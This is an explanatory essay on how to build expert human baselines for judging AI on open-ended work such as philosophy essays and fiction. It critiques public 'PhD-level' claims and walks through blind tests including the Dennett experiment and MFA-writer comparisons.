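# Building expert human baselines to judge AI on open-ended intellectual work

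## What a claim that AI matches experts has to show

An expert baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of human experts on a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's performance on the same task. A baseline is easy to get in chess because the result of the game shows who played better. Open-ended work, such as a philosophy essay, a short story or advice to a company's board, has many acceptable results and no answer key, so somebody has to judge its quality. A baseline for such work requires paying experts to do the task and then finding people qualified to judge what they produce.

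Many public claims about AI are made without building a human baseline, and the baselines that do exist are often weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them in *Position* and found the usual methods too loose and too poorly documented to support claims of "super-human" models.

### Four claims and the evidence behind them

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a 1,172-word short story that a new OpenAI model had written from a prompt asking for metafiction about AI and grief. He said it was the first time he had been "really struck by something written by AI" (The Week, 2025). He knew a machine had written the story, and he offered no human story on the same prompt for comparison.

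Elon Musk said in July 2025, at the launch of his company xAI's model Grok 4, that on "academic questions" it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* quoted him as saying "better than PhD level at everything", without the limit to academic questions. The evidence was exam results. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Musk claimed perfect scores on the SAT and near-perfect results on the GRE. Americans take these exams to enter college and graduate school respectively, before they start a doctorate. Engadget reported results on a harder test, with questions by subject experts in fields that included the humanities. Grok 4 solved about 40 percent of them, and a version that runs several agents together solved over 50 percent. Comparing these scores with PhD level would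 require people with doctorates to answer the same questions.

Greenhalgh (2025) argues on a personal blog that a PhD shows a commitment to producing knowledge and is not a benchmark for how much a person knows. If that is right, even a perfect exam score would not show that an AI matches someone with a PhD, and a better test would be something closer to writing a thesis.

Altman made the best-known claim of this kind a month later, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. PBS reported him saying that talking to it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". In BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he says GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student. He presented these comparisons as impressions. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), praised the model's "literary depth and rhythm", but its table of writing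 samples compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The announcement's one comparison with people came from an internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales, where GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". That result is evidence about those tasks, but "anything" also includes philosophy and fiction, for which OpenAI offered no human comparison.

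In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, Brockman's claim is a comparison with people. OpenAI has a test that makes such a comparison, GDPval, which sets a model's work against that of professionals in 44 occupations, but TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch materials. The human baseline in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was for ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments rather than professional work. Astra did strikingly well on it, using its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

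OpenAI had used GDPval nine months earlier to make a much better claim. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat or tied "top industry professionals" in 70.9 percent of comparisons, according to expert human judges, on "well-specified" tasks such as making presentations and spreadsheets. This claim is specific enough that a sceptic can ask how OpenAI chose the "top" professionals, or how many of the 70.9 percent were ties. GPT-5 Thinking had scored 38.8 percent on the same test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The professionals therefore did better in about six out of ten comparisons with the model that Altman had called an expert in anything.

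People have compared AI to PhDs since at least June 2024, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Rebecca Lowe, who has a PhD in philosophy, wrote that OpenAI's o1 model "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic". She was describing her own conversations with it, and added that some of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much more philosophical. Philosophers debated the remark in the comments on Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic*, a post on a philosophy news site. One commenter shared a transcript in which a paid version of ChatGPT discussed the metaphysics of E. J. Lowe, Rebecca Lowe's father. One reader called it "really more impressive" than the usual output, another put it at "middling" undergraduate level, and a third found it "not even remotely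 PhD level". They were all judging the same transcript, but each compared it with their own memory of student work.

### Why an essay needs a human comparison and a proof does not

When a computer program has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is correct whether a person or an AI wrote it, and no comparison with experts' proofs is needed. Judging how well the proof is written does require a comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who thought there was a lot to learn from them but also called one "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her complaint rests on a sense of how mathematicians normally write.

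The quality of an essay or a story can't be checked automatically, and expert readers often disagree about it. A common measure of their agreement is kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects kappa figures from several studies. In one, each of 48 stories was marked pass or fail on a list of qualities by three experts from a pool of ten. Kappa was 0.66 for the handling of theme, 0.48 for endings and only 0.27 for coherence. Across 48 studies of manuscript reviewers, the average was 0.17. When agreement is that low, whether a machine's story is marked "publishable" may depend on which reader happened to get it. Including human stories in the same pile helps, because a severe reader will then judge both human and machine stories severely.

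Experts' standards also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymized philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars came to recognize AI's formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The group was small, and the change could reflect either an unfair shift in standards or a better understanding of what the standards should be. Either way, a philosopher who says "not yet" at both the start and the end of the study may be applying different standards. If the same philosopher judges human and AI essays in one sitting, both at least face the same standard.

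### The five parts of a comparison

Any comparison between a model and experts depends on five choices: which people, what task, what conditions, which judges, and what measure. Changing any one of them can reverse the result.

Suppose a university wants to know whether a model writes philosophy as well as its lecturers do. Each lecturer takes a week to write an original argument about whether a promise made under threat is binding, and the model gets the same brief. Journal referees then read the essays in pairs, one by a lecturer and one by the model, without knowing which is which, and pick the one with the stronger argument. The model's win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer its work, is 40 percent, so the lecturers are ahead. The table shows what might have happened if the university had changed one thing and kept the rest the same. All the figures are invented,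 and the imaginary study is large enough that chance does not affect the results.

| Part changed | Original study | Altered study | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 40% |
| People | Lecturers | Second-year students | 85% |
| Task | An original argument | A survey of published positions | 65% |
| Conditions | A week to write | Two hours to write | 70% |
| Judges | Journal referees | Members of the public | 60% |
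| Measure | Stronger argument | Clearer prose | 55% |

The model comes out ahead in every altered study. In the last two rows, the essays are the same ones the referees read in the original study.

The lecturers in this example are baseliners, people whose work is compared with the AI's. The referees are judges, who identify, rank or score the work. The same people sometimes fill both roles. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared AI prose with that of 28 writers from MFA programmes (graduate degrees in creative writing). The same 28 then served as expert judges alongside lay readers, but never judged their own work.

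The choice of task probably explains much of the gap between AI's results on GDPval and its weaker results on a test from August 2026. *EuroExec* (2026) gave six leading models 413 complex questions of the kind that European executives face. An answer counted as a solution if it met at least 60 percent of a checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a scoring guide, a threshold the paper calls generous. The best models barely reached a 50 percent solve rate, while human experts passed 90 percent. Eight months earlier, GPT-5.2 had performed "at or above" expert level on GDPval. Both findings can be true, because GDPval's tasks were well specified, while much of an executive's skill lies in working out what the problem is. The tests also used different experts and scoring, so the choice of task may not explain the whole gap.

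Conditions include how much time each side gets, which tools and sources it may use, how many attempts it may make before handing one in, and any fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a chosen body of text, such as one author's books. The machine's conditions matter as much as the human ones. TechRepublic notes that the chip maker NVIDIA scored 100 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 after adding elaborate memory and tools. Without them, the model scored roughly 30 percent. A claim that Claude Opus 5 beats or loses to people at these puzzles therefore needs to specify the setup.

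In a blind comparison, judges do not know which work came from a person and which from a machine. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* withheld this information because readers tend to judge a text differently when they know AI wrote it. The choice of judges still matters under blinding, as the invented referees and members of the public show. Using another AI model as the judge is also risky. In *EuroExec*, human judges gave the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.14 out of 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.64, while AI judges gave them 4.54 and 3.45. Both sets of judges ranked the two models in the same order, but the gap between the scores was more than twice as large with AI judges.

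People most often misreport the measure. In an identification test, judges decide which text is human and which is machine-made. In a preference test, they decide which of two texts is better on a stated quality. The results can differ, because a dull machine-made essay can pass for human work and a mannerism can give away a brilliant one. Yet writers regularly treat success on an identification test as success on a preference test. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, states that GPT-3 can produce texts "comparable to those authored by professional philosophers", Daniel Dennett included. Readers in the Dennett experiment tried to pick out his real answers from a set that included machine-made ones, but they did not judge whose philosophy was better.

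Even in a preference test, the result depends on which quality judges are asked to compare, because a writer can win on one and lose on another. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, judges chose the better-written excerpt in one exercise and the excerpt closer in style to an original author's passage in another.

Scores also come in two forms. A norm-referenced score shows where work ranks relative to a group of people, called the norm group. A percentile, the usual example, can change with the choice of group even when the work stays the same. A criterion-referenced score shows whether work meets a fixed standard, regardless of how others perform. The solve rate in *EuroExec* is criterion-referenced because in principle every expert and every model could reach 100 percent, or none could. On its own, a model's solve rate measures how much of the standard the model meets. It is evidence about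 whether the model matches experts only because experts answered the questions too.

### Typical people, working professionals and the best

"Better than a typical person", "as good as a working professional" and "as good as the best" are separate claims, and each needs its own baseliners. On ARC-AGI-3, the average human tester scored 48 percent, according to TechRepublic, against Astra's 99.9. That supports the claim that Astra is better than a typical person at that task. For most open-ended work, beating a typical person would be a low bar, since a typical adult has never tried to write a publishable story or a journal article.

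The word "expert" hides the difference between the other two claims. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared AI models with writers who had MFA training, a sensible group to choose and a far more demanding one than the general public. But a result against trained writers doesn't show how AI compares with the few living novelists whom other novelists most admire. The most ambitious projects now aim for the equivalent level in philosophy. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a system called Pensatura and wants a standard "demanding enough to challenge the best philosophers working on the question". Clay also asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, as a project should before claiming it.

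A model's average result against professionals does not show whether it equals the best of them. A model could win half its comparisons against ten philosophers, each contributing the same number of essays, by winning 60 percent against eight of them and 10 percent against the other two, since (8 × 60 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 50. It would be fair to describe that average as "level with professional philosophers", but a claim that the model is "as good as the best" should be judged against the two who beat it nine times out of ten.

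## Blind tests in philosophy

One of the best-known blind tests of machine philosophy had a single baseliner, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether readers could tell Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from those of a model trained on his writing. Earlier tests had mostly asked members of the public about everyday text. In one that the paper describes, people trying to tell stories, news articles and recipes by OpenAI's model GPT-3 from human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Readers seemed likely to do better at spotting machine-written philosophy, especially if they knew the philosopher's work.

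### The Dennett experiment

The team used the most powerful version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered. Dennett gave them all his work that existed in digital form, and on 11 March 2022 they fine-tuned the model on most of it (15 books and 269 articles) to create DigiDan. They then wrote ten questions on themes from his career, most with multiple parts. One was about what a "self" is and how human beings come to think of themselves as having one.

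Dennett answered first. His answers ran from 40 to 122 words, so the experiment tested only single-paragraph answers. The team then put the same questions to DigiDan as an interviewer would, and collected four answers per question.

Researchers who keep only a model's best output are testing their own judgment along with the model, so the rules for discarding answers matter. Schwitzgebel and colleagues discarded answers that fell more than five words short of Dennett's, one that described his view in the third person, and one that might have given offence, but none for being weak. For eight of the ten questions, they discarded at most two answers. Two of Dennett's longer answers were harder to match, and the model needed 16 and 22 attempts to produce four usable replies to each. The team also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform, and cut each machine answer at the first full stop after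 it reached the target length. The cuts probably hurt the model a little, since some of its answers end before making a point.

Three groups of judges took the test. Dennett or Strasser nominated 25 experts on Dennett's work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it. Another 302 judges were volunteers who read Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 45 percent of them had PhDs. The other 98 were paid participants with at least a bachelor's degree, 83 percent of whom had never heard of Dennett. For each question, the judges saw five answers in random order and picked the one they thought was Dennett's. The experts and blog readers also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled what Dennett might say, while the paid participants rated how much it resembled what "a real human philosopher" might say.

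| Judges | Number | Questions each | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, DigiDan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 10 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 10 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Paid participants | 98 | 5 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The team had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80 percent of the time. The experts were right 51 percent of the time, with an error range of 42 to 60 percent, and did not detectably outperform the blog readers.

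With five answers to choose from, guessing would have produced 20 percent, so the experts' 51 percent was well above chance. Their ratings were less favorable to the model than their guesses. On average they rated its answers between "a little" and "somewhat" like Dennett, well below his own. The low ratings are consistent with the experts' frequent errors because DigiDan supplied four answers to every question, and one convincing answer could mislead an expert even if the other three were hopeless.

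The paid participants scored close to chance on average, though a few had probably noticed something useful. The team offered a bonus for getting at least three of the five questions right, and 14 percent earned it, compared with about 6 percent expected from pure guessing.

### How the experts got it right, and wrong

The experts did best on two questions about other philosophers, David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where 80 and 76 percent of them found the real answer. Some judges later explained that they could tell because Dennett had called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan almost always used their surnames. Knowing that Dennett was on first-name terms with his colleagues is a kind of expertise, but it doesn't help anyone judge whose philosophy is better. Without those two questions, the experts' accuracy falls to 44 percent.

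They also did well on the questions about the self (72 percent) and whether animals suffer (64 percent). From conversations afterwards, Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that judges had mostly recognised Dennett's style and views in those answers.

On two other questions, at least one machine answer got more votes from the experts than Dennett's. One question asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have none, because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked a DigiDan answer, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that some robots may already have beliefs and desires. Eight picked another machine answer, about chess computers.

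The experts' mistake was understandable, because Dennett's early work can be read as generous about ascribing beliefs to machines, and his answer seemed to conflict with it. He later told the team that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think chess computers were agents of a very limited sort. The paid participants, most of whom didn't know Dennett's views, identified his answer 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the experts. The groups were small and the gap may be due to chance, but knowing an author's published views could plausibly mislead a judge when the author puts things differently.

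The other question was whether human beings have free will, and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that anyone able to ask for reasons and weigh them already has free will, and joked that a person who lost that ability would have to be institutionalised. Eight experts chose his answer, while eleven chose one from DigiDan that called the question "huge and complex" and said there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything we do, often start by distinguishing types of freedom, and Dennett was a prominent compatibilist. One expert chose an answer that said Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, which was published in 2003, would come out the following year.

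### Sounding like Dennett and being good at philosophy

The team wanted to measure the quality of the model's philosophy. Because quality is hard to measure directly, they instead measured how hard it was to tell the two apart, and concluded that by this measure the quality was "often very high indeed".

The free will question shows what is wrong with the substitute. The winning machine answer contains hardly any argument. Experts chose it because it sounded like the beginning of something Dennett would say, which is what the team had asked them to look for. If the team had run a preference test asking which answer made the best philosophical point, some experts might have chosen differently.

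Its worst answers misrepresented Dennett. One said it was very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer and compared mistreating an animal to mistreating a stone. Another described consciousness as one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces". The experts gave both answers 1.20 out of 5, their lowest score. But the paid participants, who did not know Dennett's work, rated the consciousness answer 3.59 for resemblance to a real philosopher, higher than the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average.

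DigiDan did not copy long stretches of its training texts. A plagiarism checker found no passages resembling them, and a search for shared runs of six words or more found 21, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". Shorter matches were more common. DigiDan's answers contained 124 different five-word runs from Dennett's works in 3,240 words, or about 38 per thousand, while Dennett's new answers contained 18 in 745 words, or about 24 per thousand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggested that DigiDan might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more given to his favourite phrases than he was. Because new wording can express an old idea, a search for matching words can't show whether any of the model's ideas were new.

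The team noted that this was not a Turing test, in which the judge can ask follow-up questions. They assumed that Dennett experts would have reliably identified DigiDan in conversation, partly because it could hold so little text in memory. Current models don't have that weakness, and GPT-3 is a poor guide to their abilities in other ways too. Besides articulating a view in its owner's style, philosophy involves assessing arguments, and there is some evidence that models have improved at that. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranked models on how well they judge philosophical arguments, and newer ones typically did better, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how they compare with professional philosophers.

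### Blind ratings and stated opinions

Yibo Meng and colleagues, whose three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars was discussed earlier as a case of shifting standards, also found that what the scholars said in interviews conflicted with how they rated anonymised answers. Weinberg quotes their account. In the interviews, the scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and later criticised it on principle, on grounds of understanding, embodiment and responsibility. Throughout, they denied that AI had any standing as a philosopher. Yet when they evaluated answers blind, they credited AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophical work.

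Meng and colleagues call this "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the scholars did not update their beliefs as the systems improved. But the two judgements may be compatible, since a scholar can find a paragraph original and still hold that its producer is no philosopher, just as one can admire a chess program's move without thinking the program enjoys chess. Chiodo (2026) defends a position of this kind in *What AI philosophers lack*, arguing that human philosophy cannot be traded for AI philosophy because of what AI philosophy cannot have. Blind scores can't refute such a view, since it does not depend on how good the text is. They do count against a scholar who says that AI answers are never original but rates them as original when the source is hidden.

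For an expert baseline, the scholars' ratings of human answers matter as much as their ratings of AI answers, because a scholar who calls an AI answer "original" might mean that it is as original as a colleague's article or only that it is more original than expected.

### A competition in which every essay comes from AI

The AI Philosophy Competition tests much longer work than the Dennett experiment did. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised it "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" in a way that philosophers can see for themselves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Each entrant could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, with a report on how they made each one. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, but the rules allowed some human guidance. The judges are philosophers,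 among them Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and David Chalmers. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 pool rewards creative methods.

"Some human guidance" can describe very different levels of involvement. An entrant who knows the literature well might steer the model through many drafts. At the other extreme, an AI agent called Clips emailed the editor of Daily Nous in October about entering an essay of about 2,300 words that it had written. Weinberg (2026) explains in *A Request from an AI* that autonomous agents may compete, but the rules require a human "custodian" who gives a real name and email address, and Clips was having trouble with that requirement. The reports on method should help the judges tell how much of an essay's quality came from the person.

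The winning essay will be the AI entry that a strong panel thought best. It will be a useful example of what people can get out of current models when they try hard, but it won't be typical of what the models produce, because a competition selects the best entry. The Dennett team, by contrast, took care not to pick out the best answers.

A win also won't show that AI writes philosophy as well as philosophers do, because the contest includes no essays by philosophers. A judge may well say that the winning essay deserves publication in a good journal. That opinion would be informed, but the judge would be comparing the essay with human work from memory, knowing that a machine wrote most of it.

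Including blinded human essays in the competition would show how the best AI essay compares with professional work. Suppose the winning AI essay scores 7 out of 10, and the organisers had mixed in ten essays of similar length by published philosophers, with the names removed. If eight of the ten score above 7, the AI essay is near the bottom of the professional range, and if only one does, it is near the top. Without the human essays, nobody could tell from the AI essay's score which was true.

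The human essays would have to go through a similar selection, because a winner chosen from 200 AI entries has an advantage over ten essays that the organisers commissioned and accepted without screening. It would be fairer to compare the AI winner with the winner of an equally open call to philosophers. To learn about typical work instead, the organisers could compare randomly chosen entries from both sides.

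The topic also matters. *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, praises the judges but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. The post jokes that universities can stop hiring formal epistemologists if the judges find AI-assisted formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) as good as the real thing. Even that result would not extend to ethics or the history of philosophy.

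Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, agrees that formal epistemology is among the most promising areas for AI, together with decision theory and axiomatic metaphysics. Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI to be most useful for formalizing published theories and searching for counterexamples on a scale that no person could manage. He argues that it does not matter for this work that AI prose is often grating or that models dwell on minor technical points. A panel reading essays would mind both, so an essay competition could also underrate the technology. In October 2026 he still knew of "no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems", so his optimism was about what the existing technology could do if philosophers applied it.

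### A prize that permits AI beside one that forbids it

The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards prizes in philosophy, is trying something closer to a comparison. In 2027 it will offer two $20,000 prizes for essays in the philosophy of mind. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the traditional prize allows no AI assistance, while a one-time pilot prize allows but does not require it. Essays for both are due at the end of February, and the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winners.

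The foundation defines assistance broadly, to include any contribution to an argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence in the paper, as well as significant help with the writing beyond things like typos and citation formatting. Entrants to the pilot prize must remove anything that might reveal who they are, whether they used AI or which model they used. The foundation trusts them to disclose their use of AI and their prompts.

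Weinberg thinks one aim is to compare philosophers working with AI to philosophers working without it. For a department deciding what to allow, that may be a more useful question than whether AI matches philosophers. But comparing the two winners would be weak evidence even on that question, because there is only one essay on each side and the philosophers who choose the AI prize may differ from the others in talent, seniority or enthusiasm for technology.

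The pilot prize could allow a more promising comparison, between essays written with AI and essays written without it. AI use is optional, so some entrants may write their essays entirely alone, and the anonymity rule should keep judges from knowing which essays those are. If enough entrants do so, and honestly disclose whether they used AI, the foundation could compare the judges' verdicts on the two groups. Entrants would still have chosen for themselves whether to use AI. To remove that problem, the foundation would have to assign AI use at random, which few philosophers competing for $20,000 would welcome.

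### Whether a human author is evidence of quality

All these designs hide the author, or would be better if they did. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the Dennett experiment, has since argued that knowing a human expert wrote a text gives readers evidence that it deserves their attention. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out his case. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but argues that readers need such evidence because they have limited time and can't check everything. He thinks an expert's authorship would count as evidence even if an AI had produced the same words.

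His reason is that "human experts think differently and better than LLMs" (large language models). An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. An expert who only approves a machine's draft does not bring those sensitivities to it, because it is easy to accept a word that is roughly right but that one would never have chosen. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

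In the comments, Dale Miller accepts that human authorship is useful when deciding whether to read an unknown paper found online. But Miller thinks publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of quality that authorship then hardly matters. Another commenter replies that papers vary dramatically in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

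How much authorship matters after publication depends on how often referees make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of philosophers' essays and 10 percent of AI essays are worth a specialist's time, and that a journal accepts half of the worthwhile essays from each group. If it also accepts one weak essay in five, then for every 100 essays philosophers submit, it publishes 20 good ones and 12 weak ones, so 63 percent of the philosophers' essays it publishes are worth reading. For AI essays the figure is 22 percent, so a reader has good reason to check who wrote an essay. If the journal accepts only one weak essay in 500, the figures rise to 99 percent for philosophers and 97 percent for AI, and Miller is right. The low agreement among manuscript reviewers suggests that real journals accept weak essays considerably more often than that.

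A byline is also becoming a less reliable sign that a person wrote the paper. Noichl (2026) estimates that around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated, and readers usually can't tell which papers those are.

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on the premise that experts write better essays than AI on average, which a blind comparison could test. If they do, authorship is evidence of quality, but it would be much weaker evidence if the gap closed. One commenter already doubts that experts think better than the latest models. Judges can help settle the question only if they don't know who wrote each essay, because a judge who follows Schwitzgebel's advice and gives weight to a human byline would be assuming part of the answer.

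## Blind tests in fiction and poetry

In fiction, researchers have asked experts to choose the better of two texts, one by a person and one by a model. In the early tests, the experts preferred the human writers' work by a wide margin. In a much larger study from 2025, writers with graduate training preferred a fine-tuned model's excerpts to those of their colleagues. The models had improved by then, but the human writers were different too. The early tests used published authors writing as themselves, and the 2025 study used younger writers imitating someone else.

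### Two early wins for published authors

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared stories by language models with 12 *New Yorker* stories by professional authors. According to *CreativityPrism* (2025), which reuses the test, GPT-4 summarises the plot of a published story, and the model being tested writes a "New Yorker-style story" from the summary. In one plot, a woman leaves a maternity ward with a baby she realises is not hers and feels inexplicably happy about it.

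Ten creative writers marked 48 stories pass or fail on 14 tests of creativity. The agreement figures given earlier for theme, endings and coherence come from their marks. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' did, depending on the model. The team also tried using models as judges, but none gave verdicts that correlated positively with the writers'.

*The New Yorker* publishes a tiny fraction of the stories submitted to it, and its editors work on the ones they accept, while each model started from a few lines of summary. The result shows that the models of 2023 fell far short of some of the most carefully selected short fiction in America, but it leaves open how they would have done against a competent writer with the same summary and a free weekend.

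*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. Pron and the model each proposed 30 titles, then each wrote a short piece for all 60. Literary critics and scholars gave 5,400 ratings, and Pron won clearly. This is one of the few tests that bear on whether a model is "as good as the best", though it had only one baseliner and the model is now several generations old.

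### Fifty authors and 28 imitators

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected far more judgments on a narrower task. They asked for excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. Nearly all of the 28 human writers were students or graduates of leading American MFA programmes.

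For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage. They then wrote their own version of that passage. Three writers worked on each author, producing 150 human excerpts in total. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

The team generated AI excerpts in two ways. First, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each received the same material as the writers and produced one excerpt per author. Then the team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the events in each. They trained the model to reproduce each passage from its description, and kept the passages used in the test out of the training data. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which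 the team paired with all three human excerpts for that author.

The 28 writers then served as judges, along with 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. They compared the excerpts in each pair on quality and, in a separate exercise, on style, with the author's real passage for reference. Three of the MFA-trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, for a total of 10,920 choices across all pairs.

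| Judges and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI | Kappa, prompted | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MFA readers, style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios. These ratios compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one, so they look more extreme than win rates. The 74 percent figure, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16.

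When the AI was only prompted, the MFA readers preferred the human excerpt almost three times out of four, for both style and quality. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI excerpt, strongly for style and modestly for quality, where the study's error range runs from about 52 to 63 percent.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the companion paper, reports a larger gap for prompting, with experts preferring the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of cases. The gap is larger because the paper counts each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges, and majority votes push lopsided results further from 50 percent. If each judge independently has a 73 percent chance of preferring the human excerpt, at least two of the three will prefer it 82 percent of the time.

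By the same count, the fine-tuned excerpts won 62.2 percent of their 90 pairs on quality, or 56 to 34. The experts agreed unusually well about these pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. They mostly agreed that the machine had written the better excerpt in some pairs and the person had in others. If they had found human and machine writing interchangeable, they would have split at random within each pair and agreed much less.

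### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' minds

The team also ran the excerpts through software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones (one excerpt out of 30), and none of the human ones. Another, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The MFA readers tended to like the prompted excerpts less when Pangram scored them as more machine-like. General readers were much less bothered. In the analysis, clichés account for only about 16 percent of the link between detector scores and preferences. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, said in an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that the experts also disliked "over-explained emotions, stock metaphors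 and a smoothness that did not feel earned".

Some independent evidence suggests that models write predictably. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the opening of a professional short story and compared the author's next sentence with the model's. By a standard measure based on the probability the model assigns to each word, the author's sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the model's. The gap was larger for models trained to follow instructions, and larger for *New Yorker* stories than for stories from writing workshops.

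Further training on one novelist's books might therefore help by pulling a model away from the most predictable continuation and towards that novelist's habits. Sui did not test author-specific models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### What the baseline supports

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* prints one of the pairs in full, with one imitation of the American novelist Marilynne Robinson by a person and another by a model fine-tuned on her work. Both contain a longed-for berry, a woman named Sylvie who vanishes into the woods, a statue of a woman, a reference to Lot's wife and orphaned children. These details came from a description of Robinson's own passage, which both the writer and the model worked from. An expert praised the model's version for a line about an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own", which was a new sentence in a scene Robinson had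 invented.

The 58 percent result therefore applies to writing sentences in another writer's voice for events that someone else imagined. This takes skill, and the researchers argue that word choice, syntax and narrative framing make it a creative task. Writers also learn by imitation, as the companion paper points out. But most people who ask whether AI can write fiction as well as a novelist are also thinking about deciding what the story is.

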